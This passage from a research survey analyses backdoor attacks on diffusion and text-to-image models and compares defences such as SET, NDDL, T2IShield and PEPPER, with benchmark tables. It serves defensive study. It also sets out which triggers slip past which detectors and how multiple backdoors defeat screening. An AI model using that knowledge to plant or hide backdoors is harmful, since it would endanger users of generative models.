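Lin and colleagues call Elijah's performance limited, which is too harsh for BadDiffusion. After Elijah, the triggered outputs were as far from the cat as they were with a DDIM sampler, on which the attack largely fails, and the ordinary images hardly changed. But this model was an easy case because it was trained for 50 epochs at a poison rate of 10%, close to the minimum BadDiffusion needs to learn its backdoor. At a poison rate of 30%, the attack's error was 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.02, and Elijah might have had more trouble with that model.

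TrojDiff's row is hard to interpret, because its error was 0.07 at every poison rate from 10% to 90%, while Chen and colleagues reported errors of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. The benchmark's version may never have reproduced the cat properly. The repair did not remove the backdoor from InviBackdoor, which uses a trigger optimised to be hard to see, but it did make that model's ordinary images much better, probably just through additional training.

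TERD also inverts the trigger. It first estimates the trigger from random noise and refines the estimate with several sampler steps. It then tests models or individual inputs by comparing the recovered noise distribution with the normal one. In BackdoorDM, it correctly classified all clean and triggered inputs for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. There is no TERD result for InviBackdoor.

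Perfect scores are less surprising for starting noise than for prompts, because the distribution of clean noise is known exactly. For example, TrojDiff's blended trigger mixes 60% noise with 40% cartoon image. The mean square of the input values is then at most 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, compared with 1 for standard Gaussian noise. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values, so the standard deviation of this average for clean noise is only about 0.026. A defender could therefore detect the trigger from a single input without knowing what it looks like.

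### Screening each prompt

Prompts have no such known distribution, so detectors look for unusual behaviour inside the model while it processes a prompt. They differ mainly in what they measure:

- T2IShield examines the attention maps of the individual words. In some backdoored models, a trigger makes these maps resemble one another, which its developers call *assimilation*. One version measures this with a single matrix norm, and another compares the maps' covariances.
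- Dynamic Attention Analysis follows the attention over the denoising steps, particularly the attention given to the token that marks the end of the prompt. One version treats each token separately, and the other also models how the tokens' maps affect one another.
- NaviT2I masks one token at a time and measures how much the network's early activations change, relative to how much the prompt's meaning changes.
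- UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It generates images from several variations of a prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously similar.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, argue that such traces become unreliable when the trigger is a natural part of the sentence. Their method, SET, disturbs the attention and measures the response. In a cross-attention layer, the scores S say how well each place in the image matches each token, and V holds the tokens' values. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ:

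R^λ = softmax(λS) · V

A large λ concentrates the attention on the best-matching tokens, and a small one spreads it more evenly. The procedure is as follows:

1. The defender runs the prompt normally for the first five denoising steps and records the responses R of selected cross-attention layers.
2. They repeat this with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. They also scale the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, but they measure only the cross-attention.
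3. For every factor, layer and step, they compute the mean squared difference between R^λ and R. These numbers form a vector f(x) for the prompt x.
4. They do the same for 1,000 clean prompts, standardise the vectors and train a small encoder g to place them close to a centre c.
5. They flag any new prompt that lands outside the resulting ball.

The encoder and the ball's radius ρ come from minimising

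ρ² + (1/νN) · Σ_i max( 0, ‖g(f(x_i)) − c‖² − ρ² )

where N is the number of clean prompts and ν sets how many of them may fall outside. The defender needs no examples of triggered prompts.

A two-token example shows what the scaling measures. If the tokens have attention weights p_1 and p_2, scores a and b, and values v_1 and v_2, the response near λ = 1 changes at the rate p_1 · p_2 · (a − b) · (v_1 − v_2). This rate is about 0.20 times the difference in values when the weights are 90% and 10%, 0.007 times the difference when they are 99.9% and 0.1%, and zero when they are equal. A trigger can therefore make the response weaker or stronger than normal, depending on how it shifts attention between tokens, so SET checks for departures from the normal response in any direction.

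Li, Li and colleagues also prove that clean and triggered prompts respond differently on average. The theorem assumes that the two groups have different sensitivities, which is already most of the conclusion, and it holds only for λ close to 1. SET uses factors far from 1, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion v1.4 as AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt receives a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The IBA attack uses a sentence structure as its trigger.

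| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 99.9 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 36.3 | 40.9 |
| T2IShield, covariance | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, separate tokens | 84.0 | 74.8 | 87.6 | 79.1 | 72.1 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, linked tokens | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
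| UFID | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| SET | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

A detector that scores far below 50% is still picking up a difference between triggered and clean prompts. T2IShield scored 5.5% on IBA because triggered prompts nearly always looked more normal than clean ones. Reversing its decision would have given 94.5%, but a defender who didn't know the attack would have no reason to do so.

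SET has the best average, but part of its lead may come from tuning. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800, 44.5% with 1,200 and 70.1% with 1,500. A real defender has no triggered prompts to test which number works. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that too many clean prompts make the normal region too large, but that doesn't explain why the score rose again at 1,500. Leaving out the self-attention scaling reduced the average AUROC to 33.8%.

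The ball's boundary also causes errors. SET ranked IBA prompts well, with an AUROC of 92.9%, but only 64.9% of its yes-or-no decisions were correct. The EvilEdit test is flawed because a detector could raise its score by recognising prompts about cats. The trigger was "beautiful cat", and all the triggered prompts came from captions about cats, while the clean ones were random captions.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

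Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, observe that clean prompts with very different meanings follow a similar course during denoising. Their method, NDDL, learns this course and flags prompts that depart from it. It summarises each step t in a vector r_t with three groups of measurements: how the attention is distributed, how the latent is changing, and what the predicted noise looks like. A small network G, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next vector:

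r̂_{t+1} = r_t + G(r_t, t)

The error at each step is E_t = ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²/d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. NDDL averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the largest average as the prompt's score, because a brief anomaly would disappear in an average over the whole process. The threshold is the mean score of a separate set of clean prompts plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those scores.

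Two bounds justify this. If the network's prediction error is at most η and the backdoor changes a step by δ, the error is at most η for a clean prompt and at least ‖δ‖ − η for a triggered one. The triggered prompt's error is certain to be larger only if ‖δ‖ is more than 2η. The argument also requires the network to predict well from the unusual states that a trigger produces, though it was trained only on normal ones.

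On Stable Diffusion v1.5, NDDL's accuracy was 99.0% for BadT2I, 98.5% for EvilEdit and 98.2% for Rickrolling. It was lowest, at 96.8%, for STEBA, the attack from the *STEDiff* paper, whose own detector reached 89.3%. For Rickrolling, NDDL's accuracy fell to 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. All three groups of measurements were necessary. For BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with only the attention measurements and 73.6% with only the other two groups.

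NDDL worked best in the middle of the denoising process and worst at the beginning, whereas SET did best over the first five steps. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since SET provokes a reaction early on and NDDL waits for one to develop. A more serious disagreement concerns the older detectors, which both papers tested on Rickrolling and EvilEdit. The scores are again AUROC:

| Detector | Rickrolling, SET's test | Rickrolling, NDDL's test | EvilEdit, SET's test | EvilEdit, NDDL's test |
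|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 99.9 | 86.1 | 36.3 or 45.0 | 85.8 |
| NaviT2I | 99.9 | 89.1 | 70.8 | 95.5 |
| UFID | 37.4 | 61.7 | 49.0 | 62.2 |

Two tests of T2IShield gave conflicting results. In one, it was useless against EvilEdit, and in the other, it worked as well against EvilEdit as against Rickrolling. SET's test used photograph captions from COCO, while NDDL's used image-generator prompts from DiffusionDB. The scores may also have been calculated differently. In NDDL's results, accuracy and AUROC are mostly within a point of each other, as would be expected if AUROC were computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores.

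NDDL can also locate the trigger. For each word of a suspicious prompt, it substitutes several words with little meaning, such as "the" or "with", and measures how far the anomaly score falls. A large fall marks the word as part of the trigger. This method identified every word of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with one-word triggers and 89.2% of prompts with whole-sentence triggers.

### Rewriting the prompt

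A defender can also skip detection and change every prompt to try to break any trigger in it. Simple synonyms often fail because a backdoor may also respond to words with similar meanings. After EvilEdit made a model draw a zebra for "beautiful cat", the model also drew one for "pretty neko". *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to write a prompt that is far from the original in meaning but describes an image that would look the same. A latte might become a "beige beverage". It also adds some harmless details, because several backdoors weaken in longer prompts.

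The table shows success rates that Chew and colleagues measured with 100 COCO captions per trigger and GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack and trigger | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 19% | 38% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 95% | 0% | 73% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 34% | 0% | 3% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 48% | 37% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 4% | 1% | 5% |

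PEPPER clearly fails on only one trigger, "latte coffee", which the paper also uses to illustrate the method. It fails possibly because the model produces the target even without the trigger, as happened with some of VillanDiffusion's caption triggers. If so, no rewriting of the prompt could help. Combining PEPPER with UFID reduced this trigger's success rate to 0%.

The EvilEdit row is no evidence for any defence, because the attack had a success rate of zero with these long captions even without a defence. In a fairer test with short prompts and the trigger "mb pen", EvilEdit succeeded every time after synonym replacement and 99% to 100% of the time after ordinary paraphrasing, but at most 1% of the time after PEPPER.

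EvilEdit's failure on long captions also casts doubt on SET's test, which used COCO captions with the same trigger phrase. If many of those prompts never produced the target, the test penalized detectors for missing triggers that had no effect. But EvilEdit may not always fail so completely. Lin and colleagues also used COCO captions, with a different trigger, and measured a success rate of 61.1% for the attack.

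PEPPER rewrites every prompt without checking it first, so its drawbacks affect all users, including those of clean models. For Rickrolling, its FID on clean captions was 31.76, compared with about 23 to 24 for T2IShield. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, rewrote the prompts almost as well as GPT-4.1.

### Repairing a text-to-image model

Screening and rewriting leave the backdoor in place. T2IShield can go further: once it has flagged a prompt, it locates the trigger and edits the model so that the trigger means the same as an empty text. BackdoorDM tested this on backdoors that replace a dog with a cat, along with a defence that only swaps words for synonyms. The success rates use GPT-4o as the judge:

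| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, T2IShield | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, T2IShield | ASR, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.9% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 84.3% | 0% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% | 45.0% |

Judged by attack success rate alone, T2IShield removed every backdoor, but it also reduced clean accuracy to exactly zero. On these figures, the repaired models could no longer draw anything users asked for. The figures may reflect an error in the run or in the table, because Chew and colleagues found that models repaired with T2IShield still produced reasonable images and that several of the backdoors survived.

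Synonym replacement made BadT2I's backdoor about twice as effective, and Lin and colleagues do not explain why. It may have failed against Rickrolling because the trigger letter stayed in the prompt. The full defence also converts look-alike characters into ordinary Latin letters, which would remove such triggers, but the benchmark used only synonym replacement.

The choice of judge can even change which of two attacks appears more successful. DreamBooth succeeded more often than EvilEdit when an image classifier judged the outputs (43.3% against 37.1%), but less often when GPT-4o judged them (51.3% against 61.1%). The underlying model has an even larger effect. Moving from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to v2.0 reduced DreamBooth's success rate from 51.3% to 4.4% and BadT2I's object replacement from 40.3% to 8.3%, while Rickrolling still reached 83.7%. A defence tested on v2.0 could therefore look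 very effective against DreamBooth and BadT2I simply because those attacks rarely succeed on that model.

Some repair methods remove neurons instead of editing a trigger's meaning. Diff-Cleanse does this after inverting a noise trigger. Lin and colleagues compared neuron activity with and without triggers. They found that some neurons in a BadDiffusion model reacted much more strongly to triggered noise at the start of sampling. In a DreamBooth model, the differences between neurons were smaller and appeared later, so it may be harder to find which ones to remove.

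### What a second or hundredth backdoor changes

The arguments in this part follow from how the methods work and have not been tested on models with several backdoors, except where a result is cited.

Each trigger inversion search ends with one pattern. If a model has ten noise triggers, each is a separate solution to the equation for τ, and the search will probably settle on whichever is easiest to reach. The defender can remove that backdoor and search again, but has to decide when to stop. Suppose a search has a 20% chance of finding nothing even though triggers remain, and the defender stops after the first failure. The chance of removing all ten is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Requiring two failures in a row raises it to 66%. Each removal may also reduce image quality, as it did with TrojDiff in the benchmark.

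An input check based on one recovered trigger could miss the others. Testing only whether the starting noise is Gaussian doesn't have this problem, because the test doesn't depend on any particular trigger. A user who draws the noise with their own code avoids noise triggers altogether.

Neither option is available for MixBridge, because its input is a photograph. Qin and colleagues are therefore probably right to doubt that noise defences carry over to it. Clean photographs have no simple known distribution, so a defender can't detect a shift in the input simply by computing averages. A defender could still search for patches that produce similar outputs from many different photographs. But MixBridge used ten target pictures for each backdoor, so the outputs would collapse to a small group of pictures rather than one.

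**Prompt screening.** SET, NDDL and the other detectors score one prompt at a time, so the number of backdoors doesn't have to be known. How well they work depends on which trigger is in the prompt. The earlier results suggest that if a model had both a Rickrolling backdoor and an EvilEdit backdoor, NaviT2I would nearly always catch the Rickrolling trigger and often miss the EvilEdit one.

More backdoors could increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 has a trigger, there are about 100 false alarms for each real one. With a hundred backdoors, each triggered that often, about half of the alarms would be real.

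The number of backdoors affects detection indirectly, because SET and NDDL determine what is normal from the suspect model's responses to clean prompts. If hundreds of backdoors have distorted the model's ordinary behaviour, the range that counts as normal becomes wider and less useful. Some of the clean prompts might also contain triggers by accident. This is a small problem when the triggers are rare words, and SET discards the most unusual prompts when it computes the centre.

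Locating triggers is less reliable. If a prompt contains two independent triggers, NDDL may identify neither, because the anomaly score can stay high when it replaces only one. NDDL works for "cool car" because that backdoor needs both words, so replacing either one disables it. A defender could replace words in pairs, but this would require many more runs.

PEPPER, which rewrites prompts, also works without knowing the triggers or their number. But if a model has several backdoors, the attacker needs only one trigger that still works. In tests by Chew and colleagues, PEPPER reduced the success rate to 12% or less for eight of nine triggers. If one model contained all nine, the attacker could still use the exception, "latte coffee". The new wording might also activate a different backdoor, and if the triggers are ordinary words, this risk grows with the number of backdoors.

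T2IShield needs a triggered prompt for every trigger it removes, so a backdoor that nobody activates stays in the model. The number of triggers matters more than the number of backdoors. Disabling Hydra's 500 backdoors might take as few as eight edits or as many as 500, depending on whether the attackers reused their triggers. Hundreds of edits could seriously damage the model, as EvilEdit's did in the Hydra benchmark. Edits that turn triggers into empty text may interfere less than edits that replace one object with another, such as sunglasses with sandwiches, but their effects would still accumulate.

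Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data requires no knowledge of the triggers and acts on all the backdoors at once. But it is a weak defense, as BadT2I's patch and Hydra's backdoors showed.

### Detector scores against Hydra

The Hydra preprint provides the most direct evidence on a model with many backdoors. Wang and colleagues ran two detectors, T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis, with default settings and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The versions of T2IShield scored 8% to 32%, and those of Dynamic Attention Analysis scored 20% to 66%.

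These results are very poor. If half of the test prompts had triggers, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 67%. However, the number of backdoors may not be the cause, because Hydra's triggers change one concept and leave the rest of the prompt alone, and T2IShield can struggle with such backdoors even when there is only one. In Lin and colleagues' attention maps, assimilation was obvious for VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture, but absent for EvilEdit, which replaces an object.

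The default settings may have lowered the scores too. F1 depends on the threshold, and a threshold chosen for other models can give a low F1 score to a detector that ranks prompts correctly, as SET's results for IBA showed. Researchers who develop an attack also have little reason to tune the detectors they test it against. They could test whether the number of concept pairs itself makes detection harder by running the same detectors on Hydra models with one, 50 and 500 pairs, setting the thresholds on clean prompts each time.
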